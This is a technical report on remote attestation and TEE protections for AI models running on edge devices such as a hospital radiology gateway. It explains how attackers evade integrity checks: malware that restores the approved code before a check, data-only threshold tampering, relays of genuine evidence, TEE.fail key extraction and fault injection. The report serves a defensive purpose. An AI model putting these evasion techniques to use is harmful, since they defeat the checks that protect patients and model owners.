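| 09:00:04 | The server accepts the evidence and permits the session |
| 09:00:05 | The malware returns |

The evidence is genuine and fresh. The nonce shows that the gateway signed it after 09:00:00, but not which program was running at 08:59:50 or 09:00:05. This is a "time of check to time of use" (TOCTOU) problem. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon (2020) point out in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* that keeping the attestation schedule secret doesn't help, because the request itself warns the malware. In their example, malware on sensors that measure a city's electricity consumption could falsify the readings for a whole billing period and restore the approved software just before the check.

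An attacker may be able to take control of a program without replacing it. Suppose the gateway is free of malware at 09:00, but at 09:20 a malformed image exploits a memory error in the running image decoder. The attacker now controls the decoder, but its file on disk is unchanged, so hashing that file again with a new nonce would still give the approved value.

### MITRE's draft and its collaborators

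*A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) sets out requirements for checking a machine throughout its use. MITRE wrote it with two companies, Fr0ntierX and Invary. It is a public review draft dated May 2026 and reports no tests, and an open-source implementation is still future work. In *MITRE's New Continuous Remote Attestation Framework for the AI Era*, Rogers (2026) wrote in September that the draft was open for review. His support isn't independent, because he is the chief executive of Invary, which provides the kind of runtime checking the framework calls for.

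The framework uses what MITRE calls a split verifier. One program inside the TEE collects evidence, and another, inside or next to the TEE, compares it with reference values. A publisher then sends the signed result to the organisation that acts on it. The raw evidence stays on the machine because it could reveal private details and because a kernel check may examine gigabytes of memory, too much to send every minute.

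On the gateway, the hospital would control this verifier, as it would any local verifier. Under the draft, customers can't override the platform vendor's reference values, so a dishonest administrator couldn't approve a modified kernel. Spina and colleagues also recommend adding a hash of the verifier's own policy to the evidence. But they rely on the cloud provider's building security to prevent physical attacks, and the gateway has no such protection when the hospital itself is a possible attacker.

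### Three layers and one verdict

The verifier judges three layers of evidence:

| Layer | What it covers | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Whether the TEE is genuine, its firmware is recent enough and debugging is off | Pass or fail |
| Image | Whether the software, model and safety rules match the approved versions | Pass or fail |
| Runtime | Whether important kernel tables have changed, and whether programs start processes or open network connections outside an approved list | Pass, alert or fail |

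A decision matrix combines these results. If any layer fails, the overall result is a fail and the organisation withdraws its trust immediately. An alert without a fail notifies the organisation but leaves permission in place, so operators can learn what normal behaviour looks like before they enforce a rule. For example, if the gateway's inference program contacted an unknown server during the first month, the company might only receive an alert. If it did so later, the company might withhold the model's key.

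The framework doesn't need to hash a large model separately, because the TEE decrypts the weights with authenticated encryption, which detects any change to the encrypted file. This avoids a second pass over the file, but the TEE still has to process every byte, and the check doesn't detect changes to the weights after decryption.

The recommended interval for runtime checks is 60 seconds, but each organisation can choose its own and can also request a check at any time. A machine that sends nothing for two intervals fails the check. If a machine fails, Spina and colleagues recommend revoking its keys and installing a replacement from scratch instead of repairing it. Revoking the keys can't recover weights that an attacker has already copied.

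Some evidence also covers the time between checks. Linux can log each program it loads, so malware that ran for ten seconds would leave an entry unless the attacker had taken over the kernel. A hash of a kernel table shows only its contents at the time of the check, so malware could change the table after one check and restore it before the next without being detected.

Spina and colleagues list other attacks that the framework can miss. An attacker might redirect kernel functions without changing the tables, or stay within the approved pattern of behaviour. Data-only attacks, which change values in memory without making the program run unusual code, are out of scope. On the gateway, an attacker could lower the confidence threshold in the running program's memory from 0.90 to 0.60. The approved program would then release drafts it should withhold, while its code, processes and network connections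 stayed normal.

### What a small or disconnected device could meet

The framework has three profiles. Hardware covers only the platform layer, Workload adds the image layer, and Full adds runtime checks.

VECODI's heart monitor could probably meet the aim of the Hardware profile, since its chip can sign evidence about its own state. The Workload profile would be harder to meet because much of the image evidence comes from Linux logs and software containers, which a microcontroller doesn't have. A hash of its entire firmware could serve the same purpose, though. The Workload profile also requires a publisher that signs results with an algorithm designed to resist quantum computers, such as ML-DSA. The shortest ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes, more than twice the size of ML-EAT's two tokens combined.

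The Full profile relies on Linux monitoring tools, so the monitor couldn't meet it as written. Any runtime check would also have to wait for the current inference to finish, because VECODI turns interrupts off during inference. Similarly, according to the draft, checks on industrial controllers must not delay time-critical work.

The gateway runs Linux and could collect most of the evidence, but under the default settings it would fail attestation two minutes after losing its network connection. The company could set a longer interval. The draft permits MQTT, a messaging protocol suited to intermittent connections, but has no separate profile for devices that work offline. A disconnected gateway could still check itself and have its TEE erase the model's key after a failed check, but the company wouldn't find out until the connection returned.

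### Recording the last change to program memory

RATA, a research design by De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon, detects malware that has already removed itself. A small hardware module records when a microcontroller's program memory last changed. Software can't alter this record, and the device includes it in the signed evidence.

Suppose malware alters a sensor's program at 02:00 and restores the approved version at 08:59. The program's hash is correct at 09:00, but the record includes the change at 08:59. If the last authorised update was in September, the server can detect that something is wrong.

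One version of RATA uses a protected clock. The other uses the server's challenges as time markers. The time each challenge was sent shows the server which two checks the change happened between. In this version, the device must authenticate each request, or malware could supply false markers.

RATA also makes checks faster, because the device doesn't need to hash its program again if nothing has changed. *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024) reports a check time of about 50 milliseconds on an 8 MHz microcontroller with 8 KB of program memory. VRASED, the design RATA builds on, takes about one second.

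RATA needs hardware that ordinary chips don't include. It is also a poor fit for the gateway, where Linux copies programs into general-purpose memory each time they start, so legitimate changes would happen constantly. Even on a microcontroller, RATA monitors only program memory, so it would miss both the lowered confidence threshold and a return-oriented attack, which reuses fragments of the approved program.

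### Recording a program's path

Control-flow attestation can detect a return-oriented attack because it records the order in which a program's instructions run. In C-FLAT, an early design, the device adds each short block of code it executes to a running hash. The verifier compares the final hash with the hashes of known valid paths. A program that jumps between code fragments in an unapproved order produces a hash that matches none of them.

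The verifier must know which paths are valid, and a large program has a huge number of them. *EXIA*, a February 2026 security conference paper by Huang, Kao and colleagues, adds that a more detailed record makes verification more accurate but takes more storage.

Data-only attacks can escape detection because the program still follows a valid path. Neural networks are particularly vulnerable because most perform the same sequence of multiplications and additions for every image. An attacker who changed the weights in memory would change the diagnosis but not the path.

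A related method, data-flow attestation, tracks how values move through a program. It can detect some of these attacks, but it usually requires special analysis of the program or changes to it. According to Huang and colleagues, neither method detects a malicious write that leaves both the control flow and the data flow unchanged.

### Recording every input

Huang and colleagues propose checking what enters the program instead of what it does afterwards. An attack on a program inside a TEE has to begin with something from outside, such as a malformed image. Their system, EXIA, uses External-Input Attestation, which records every input before the program can use it:

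1. The ordinary operating system delivers an input to a protected recorder, which runs at a higher privilege level than the program.
2. The recorder copies the input into memory that the operating system can't reach, so nobody can change it after the measurement.
3. The recorder hashes the input and adds the result to a chain.
4. The program processes the input, and the user receives the answer along with the chain's latest value.
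5. The user computes the same chain from the inputs they sent and compares the two values.

As with KNOX's chain, the final value changes if the operating system adds, removes, changes or reorders an input. An attacker who takes over the program can't erase the input used to do it, because the recorder has already added it to the chain and the program can't write to the recorder's memory. Recording inputs also exposes data-only attacks that arrive through an unexpected input.

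The researchers built one prototype on an AMD server and another on an emulated version of Penglai, a TEE for RISC-V processors. Neither test used edge hardware. On the AMD server, EXIA added between 1.15% and 18.30% to the inference time of LeNet-5, a small image classifier, and between 0.53% and 2.58% for the larger AlexNet. The overhead fell as the program processed more images together, so it should be near the higher end of each range on a gateway that handles one scan at a time.

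Hashing took most of the added time, at 1.51 milliseconds for every 4 KB. At that speed, a 10 MB scan would take almost four seconds. But the prototype's hashing seems unusually slow, since 4 KB would take about 3.5 microseconds at the benchmark speed used earlier for SHA-256 on a small Arm computer. A better implementation could therefore be much faster, and Huang and colleagues suggest hardware acceleration.

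EXIA works only if the verifier knows every input. The hospital could check its own gateway, but the company couldn't check it without seeing the patients' scans. A security camera is even harder to check, because nobody knows in advance what it will record.

A matching chain doesn't show that the inputs were safe. If the hospital unknowingly sends a scan file that contains an exploit, both sides hash the same file and the values match. EXIA treats this as a reliability problem, although an attacker could use such a file to lower the confidence threshold. The user also checks the chain only after receiving the answer, and a compromised program may already have leaked data by then.

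### Sharing a processor with inference

Repeated checks take processor time away from the model. In *Practical Attestation for Edge Devices Running Compute Heavy Machine Learning Applications*, Abidi, Kumar and Sen measured this effect in 2021 on a Raspberry Pi 3. The device's secure world took about two seconds to hash the 8.5 MB Linux kernel, and inference stopped during that time.

Checking the kernel in small pieces, one after another, would cause shorter pauses. But roving malware could move into a piece that the secure world had just checked and restore the piece it left. The researchers' system, PracAttest, makes this harder by choosing both the piece and the time at random. It divides the kernel into 2,130 segments of 4 KB and repeats these steps:

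1. It pauses the application and hashes one randomly chosen segment.
2. It reads the latest measurement of how busy the processor was.
3. It multiplies that percentage by a maximum wait, which the tests set to about a tenth of the usual inference time.
4. It waits for a random time between zero and the result, while the application runs.

If the maximum wait is 100 milliseconds and the processor is 60% busy, the next check comes within 60 milliseconds. Checks run more often when the device is idle.

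Abidi and colleagues compared PracAttest with Shadow-Box, an earlier system that measures processor use only once a second. These are the average times in seconds:

| Application | Inference without checks | Inference with PracAttest | Kernel check, Shadow-Box | Kernel check, PracAttest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution measurement | 0.90 | 0.95 | 701 | 14.3 |
| Traffic signal control | 0.53 | 0.54 | 947 | 12.2 |
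| Face identification | 1.36 | 1.40 | 18.9 | 15.4 |

PracAttest was 50 to 80 times faster than Shadow-Box in the two applications that kept the processor busy. Shadow-Box did almost as well in face identification, which left the processor idle for long periods.

PracAttest's times are for checking about three quarters of the segments, or 1,608 random choices. If roving malware occupies k of the n segments, the chance that it escapes l choices is

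(1 − k/n)ˡ

Malware has about a 0.05% chance of surviving the first round if it infects ten segments, but a 47% chance if it fits into a single 4 KB segment.

The study covers only changes to code, not return-oriented, data-only or physical attacks, and it relies on a Linux kernel feature to check the application's files. Its two-second figure is out of date for newer hardware. The Arm computer in the earlier hashing example could hash 8.5 MB in about 7 milliseconds, not counting the time to switch worlds or read memory. Large language models have since made hashing time a problem again.

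### Choosing how often to check

The right interval depends on the cost of a check and on how long the company can tolerate an undetected compromise. Let c be the duration of one check, T the time from the start of one check to the start of the next, f the largest share of processor time that the company will spend on checks, and W the longest compromise it will tolerate. An attack that begins just after one check has read the affected memory can last until the next check finishes, T + c later. The interval must therefore satisfy

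c/f ≤ T ≤ W − c

Suppose a check takes two seconds and stops inference, as on the Raspberry Pi 3. If the company allows 5% of the processor's time and 60 seconds of compromise, it can choose any interval from 40 to 58 seconds:

| Interval | Processor time used | Average time to detection | Longest time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 20% | 7 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 40 seconds | 5% | 22 seconds | 42 seconds |
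| 58 seconds | 3.4% | 31 seconds | 60 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 0.3% | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |

If the company could tolerate only 30 seconds, no interval would work, and it would have to allow more processor time or use a faster check. For a microcontroller with the same 5% allowance, replacing VRASED's one-second check with RATA's 50-millisecond check would shorten the minimum interval from 20 seconds to one second.

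Malware can hide from checks that run at regular intervals. If the intervals vary randomly between 2 and 58 seconds, the longest time to detection is still 60 seconds, but the average interval falls to 30 seconds, which raises the overhead to 6.7%.

The company can choose W by considering what an attacker could do in that time. At 100 megabits per second, copying the 773 MB Llama file from AgenTEE's tests would take about 62 seconds. Copying the 13.59 MiB MobileNetV2 file would take just over one second, so a check every minute would detect the theft too late. Altered diagnoses are easier to stop, because the gateway can hold each result until the next check passes. A wait of up to a minute would be acceptable for most scans, but perhaps not for a suspected stroke.

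These calculations assume that every check detects the attack. If each check has only a 50% chance of detecting it, independently of the others, the company needs seven checks for a 99% chance of detection. To fit seven into the same 60 seconds, it would have to check every 8.3 seconds, which would take 24% of the processor's time. If the check covers only code and the attacker has changed only the confidence threshold, the chance of detection is zero no matter how often the company checks.

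## How relayed reports and stolen keys defeat the check

The check is only useful if the evidence describes the machine that will run the model. In a relay attack, an altered machine forwards the server's challenge to a genuine device and passes verification by presenting that device's answer as its own. An attacker with a stolen attestation key doesn't need a genuine device, because they can sign any description they like and it will also pass verification.

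### A genuine gateway answers for an altered one

Suppose the hospital has two licensed gateways, and a technician has modified the first to save a copy of everything it receives. When the company's server sends the first gateway a nonce, that gateway forwards it to the second. The second gateway measures its own approved software and signs the result, and the first gateway returns the signed result to the server. The signature, measurements and nonce are all correct, and the detour may add only a few milliseconds. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) described this problem, in which a compromised machine presents another machine's properties as its own.

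What the technician gains depends on how the server sends the model's key. If the server encrypts the key so that only the TEE that signed the evidence can read it, the first gateway can't use it. If the server sends the key over the open connection without encrypting it this way, the first gateway can read it.

People who send data to a device face the same risk. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who reads a client's requests and forwards them to the genuine service. The client gets correct answers, so it has no reason to suspect anything.

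### Seven ways to tie evidence to a connection

The usual defence is to make the evidence valid for only one connection. Most systems use TLS, as do AgenTEE's realms. In a typical TLS 1.3 handshake, the client chooses a secret number x and sends gˣ, and the server chooses y and sends gʸ. Both can now calculate gˣʸ, but an eavesdropper can't. They derive the connection's encryption keys from gˣʸ and the messages exchanged so far. The server also signs those messages with a separate private key, and its certificate contains the matching public key.

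Attested TLS adds evidence from a TEE before, during or after this handshake. The evidence has a field that the software can fill with any value, and designers use it to tie the evidence to the connection. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, analysed seven choices for evidence sent during the handshake:

| | Value in the evidence | Systems that used it |
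|---|---|---|
| 1 | Client's TLS nonce | Meta's AI service, in an earlier design |
| 2 | Separate attestation nonce | None listed |
| 3 | Early exporter, a value calculated from the client's first message | None listed |
| 4 | Server's public key | None listed |
| 5 | Attestation nonce and early exporter | None listed |
| 6 | Attestation nonce and server's public key | Edgeless Systems Contrast, Cocos AI, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype and Meta's updated design |
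| 7 | Attestation nonce, server's public key and early exporter | An earlier IETF draft |

They used ProVerif, a program that searches a model of a protocol for sequences of messages that break a stated rule. The attacker in the model controls the network and may also obtain the server's TLS private key. In simplified form, the rule is

Client(ev, x) and Server(ev, y) ⇒ x = y

x and y stand for the secrets of two connections. If the client accepts evidence ev that the server produced, both must have used the same connection. The researchers tested this at three levels: the shared value gˣʸ, the key that protects the client's handshake messages, and the key that protects the client's application data. The third level matters most to the radiology company because that key would protect the data it sends. A design that meets a higher level also meets the lower ones.

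All seven choices allowed relay attacks. A nonce fails because the attacker can forward it. The early exporter adds little in the modelled handshakes because it depends on the client's first message, not on any secret the two sides share. The server's public key is a stronger choice because an attacker who copies the certificate still can't sign the handshake. But an attacker with the matching private key can send the client their own gʸ, sign the handshake and attach the genuine evidence. The attacker then shares the connection's keys with the client.

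These attacks work even when the encryption and hash functions are strong. The paper passed peer review for the security conference ESORICS 2026, and the researchers published their models for others to run.

### One CVE and several advisories

CVE-2026-33697, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, covers only Cocos AI, a platform that runs AI workloads in protected virtual machines. According to MITRE's *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* (2026), the flaw affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on AMD and Intel hardware. Its severity score is 7.5 out of 10. To exploit it, an attacker must first extract the server's TLS private key, for example through physical access or a side channel. An assessment added the day after publication recorded no known exploitation.

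The key could also leak without anyone touching the server. In their September Internet-Draft, *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) point out that poor random numbers can make the key predictable. Some AMD Zen 5 processors could return insufficiently random values while reporting success, although Sardar and colleagues don't claim this compromised any particular attested TLS product.

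Cocos AI accepted the finding. In *TLS and TEEs*, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina argue that the protocol is secure as long as the private key stays inside the TEE, but agree that security shouldn't depend on that alone. They also point out that the flaw doesn't let anyone forge a hardware report.

Version 0.9.0 changed the design. As Oina and Miladinovic, in *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, describe it, the client completes the handshake and then sends a nonce. The server puts the following value in its evidence:

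H(public key ‖ Exporter(label, nonce))

The TLS exporter calculates a value from a connection's secrets. An attacker in the middle has separate connections to the client and the server, which produce different exporter values. Evidence from one connection therefore fails on the other, even if the attacker has the server's private key.

The verifier also has to check the value properly. In August, Cocos AI published two critical advisories about its handshake-based design. According to one, the software could accept AMD evidence with this field empty or missing, which would make any choice of binding useless.

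Edgeless Systems published an advisory in July, and Privasys replaced its design in September with one that attests after the handshake. The Confidential Computing Consortium's vulnerable prototype is now archived. Sardar and colleagues say that Meta's service and Contrast remain vulnerable, and they list no advisory from Meta. According to Miladinovic and colleagues, the security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's design without finding the relay attack.

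The draft's list of 14 published vulnerability records overstates the number of separate flaws. Three of the records describe the original Cocos AI problem in different databases, and a critical one from Edgeless Systems concerns substituted software images, not relays. The draft is also an advocacy document, and its call for every developer to abandon attestation during the handshake is not an IETF decision.

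### The unsettled standard

The IETF created a working group, Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT), to standardise attested TLS. FOSDEM's *Standardization and Open-source Implementation of Attested TLS for Confidential Computing* describes how attacks on the earlier designs led its speakers to propose attesting after the handshake. Usama and Tiru (2026) present a version that uses exporters to tie the evidence to a connection whose server has already authenticated itself. Usama is Sardar, who therefore has a stake in the debate as well as expertise.

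The rival proposal, *Attestation in TLS/DTLS* (Sheffer, 2026), keeps attestation in the handshake. Sardar and colleagues object that its binding contains no shared secret. The proposal now also includes a later attestation step, which they think may stop relays but would make the early step unnecessary.

Attesting after the handshake creates a different problem: an application could start sending data before the verifier has approved the machine. Paul Wouters raised this at a 2025 IETF meeting, according to the minutes, *SEAT*. TLSLatch, a prototype from Gu and colleagues, holds back outgoing traffic until verification succeeds. Its evidence covers the server's gʸ, so an attacker who substitutes another value fails the check, and one who reuses gʸ can't calculate the keys without y.

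The group was far from a decision in March 2026. According to IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting*, only seven of the 26 people who answered a poll had read the latest version of the early-attestation draft. Rosomakho, who reviewed Sardar's comparison of the three approaches, found it useful but thought some of its conclusions were stronger than the text supported. For example, Sardar seemed to assume that evidence produced before the handshake could be arbitrarily old.

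### What carries over to the gateway

The affected products run on servers, where a client requests attestation evidence from a remote machine. The gateway usually connects to the company's server as the client and supplies the evidence itself. Sardar and colleagues modelled only server authentication and make no claims about other arrangements, so their result does not prove that a particular phone or camera is vulnerable.

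The principle still applies, since forwarding works the same way in either direction. If the gateway's evidence contains only the company's nonce, another machine can use it. Sheffer's proposal covers a device that proves its state to a network access point. In *When to Attest?*, Song, Sardar and colleagues (2025) consider both timings for groups of small connected devices. Sardar and colleagues also report similar problems in a proposal to add attestation to a lightweight key exchange for constrained devices.

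Attesting after the handshake suits long sessions because the company can send a new nonce every minute over the same connection, as MITRE's continuous checks would require. But each check takes another exchange of messages, which uses energy and could be slow on a poor mobile connection.

The condition in the CVE is also easier to meet at the edge. Someone who wants a private key from a server in a data centre has to get into the building or find a flaw they can exploit remotely, whereas the hospital's technicians already have physical access to the gateway.

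### Why one attestation key is enough

Tying evidence to a connection doesn't help if the attacker has the attestation key. They can open their own connection to the company, calculate the correct exporter value and sign it together with the approved measurements. The company then encrypts the model's key to a public key the attacker chose. Unlike a relay, this attack doesn't need a genuine device that is online and running approved software.

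In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a company called Synkhronix published an attack of this kind, TEE.fail. They placed a device between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory to record the encrypted data. The equipment cost less than $1,000. The processors encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, so repeated patterns can reveal secrets without anyone breaking the encryption.

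The attack affected Intel SGX, Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, all TEEs for general-purpose processors. The researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines and used them to forge evidence that passed verification. They also showed that forged evidence could undermine Nvidia's graphics processor protection, which relies on a protected virtual machine on the main processor. A customer could then receive false evidence that an AI workload was running in a TEE.

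Intel and AMD responded that physical attacks like TEE.fail are outside their products' threat models, and TEE.fail has no CVE number. Sardar and colleagues contrast its lack of a score with the 7.5 given to their own CVE-2026-33697, and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is misleading because the missing score reflects what the vendors chose to cover, not how much damage the attack can do. One way to obtain the key in CVE-2026-33697 is also a physical attack much like TEE.fail.

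TEE.fail doesn't apply directly to most edge devices. A phone's memory is usually soldered in place, which makes it harder to insert a recording device. But TrustZone doesn't itself encrypt memory, so an attacker who reached the memory of a device that uses TrustZone might have less work to do.

### Faults in microcontrollers and leaked phone keys

Microcontrollers keep more of their memory inside the chip, so an attacker may interfere with the processor instead. In a fault injection attack, the attacker briefly disturbs the supply voltage to make the processor skip or corrupt an instruction. If that instruction sets up the boundary between the normal and secure worlds, normal-world code may be able to read the keys.

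Some manufacturers added duplicate checks, so one fault was no longer enough. *Oops..! I Glitched It Again!* (Saß, Mitev and Sadeghi, 2023) describes a system that injects several coordinated faults. They tested it on four commercial chips with TrustZone-M, two of which had specific protections against fault injection. Successfully injecting four faults in a row took about a day on average. Newer chips may resist better, but the result is relevant to VECODI because its proofs depend on an attestation key in the same kind of secure world.

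People have extracted factory attestation keys from Android phones and shared them online. Someone with such a key can make a modified phone produce a valid certificate showing a locked bootloader and a Verified boot state.

Google publishes a list of revoked keys, but revoking a factory key affects more than one phone. Android's compatibility rules let manufacturers give the same attestation key to 100,000 devices so that apps can't use it to identify a person. If one phone leaks the key, Google has to choose between trusting the attacker and rejecting up to 100,000 phones, nearly all of which are uncompromised.

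Remote Key Provisioning, Google's replacement for factory keys, avoids most of this conflict because its certificates expire quickly and Google can revoke a single phone. Each phone proves its identity to Google with its own key, but different apps see different attestation keys, so apps can't use those keys to track a phone between them. An attacker who extracted the phone's identity key could still request new certificates until Google noticed and blocked that phone.

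### Comparing the defences

| Defence | What it helps against | Main limit | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered device with evidence tied to its connection | Relays | Fails if the attestation key leaks | The company can link every session to one device |
| Proximity or location check | Relays over long distances | A nearby genuine device can still answer | Reveals where the device is |
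| A separate key for each device | One theft affecting many devices | Doesn't prevent the theft | The key can identify the device, unless a service hides it |
| Revocation | Continued use of a stolen key | Works only after someone discovers the theft | Online lookups can reveal when a device is in use |
| Tamper-resistant hardware | Key extraction | Raises the cost without making extraction impossible | Little by itself, but the owner can't easily inspect what it does |

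Registration is only useful with a tied connection. If the company expects the first gateway's key, the second gateway can't answer the challenge in its place. But without a tied connection, an unlicensed computer could still pass the check by forwarding the challenge to the first gateway, whose key would match.

A proximity check measures how long the device takes to respond, since no signal travels faster than light. A signal that takes time t for the round trip can't have come from further away than

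distance = speed of light × t/2

One millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to a distance of 150 km. If the time a gateway takes to sign varies by 0.1 milliseconds, the verifier can't detect a detour of 15 km. Precise checks need special hardware that responds almost instantly, and even then they can't distinguish two gateways in the same room.

Another approach is to check who controls the location. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes proving that a machine belongs to a trusted organisation whose premises make physical attacks infeasible. This also addresses relays, because a relay needs a leaked private key in robust versions of attested TLS. Under the paper's assumptions, such a leak requires a physical attack. The defence is reasonable for a cloud provider but not for the gateway, because the trusted organisation would be the hospital.

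Revocation can limit licence fraud that lasts for months. The company might notice two machines using the same identity, or a gateway reporting scan counts that are inconsistent with its earlier ones. But an attacker needs only one successful check to obtain the model's key, so revocation may come too late to protect the weights.

### When the attacker owns the device

The vendors can more easily justify excluding physical attacks in a data centre, where guards and locked racks keep strangers away and the customer's main concern is often malware or a dishonest administrator working remotely. Chips that resist every physical attack would also cost more and might run more slowly.

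Yet vendors also market the technology for places without those protections. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) reports that Intel, AMD and Nvidia all promote it for edge servers, which are often in remote locations where physical access is a top threat. It adds that none of them makes the exclusion prominent.

A criminal who breaks into the hospital gateway over the network can't attach anything to its memory or disturb its power supply, so attestation can still provide good evidence against them. A thief or a technician can do both, with no time limit. If the company adopts a threat model that excludes physical attacks, it leaves out the attackers who led it to want protection from the device's holder.

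The exclusion is most costly for the secrecy of the weights, because every gateway holds the same model. Suppose the company supplies 500 hospitals, and each has an independent 0.5% chance per year that someone will extract the model. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 92%

Giving each gateway its own keys doesn't change this figure, because the attacker needs to defeat only one gateway. Separate keys do limit the harm from altered diagnoses, because an attacker who takes over one gateway can harm that hospital's patients but would have to repeat the physical attack to harm patients elsewhere.
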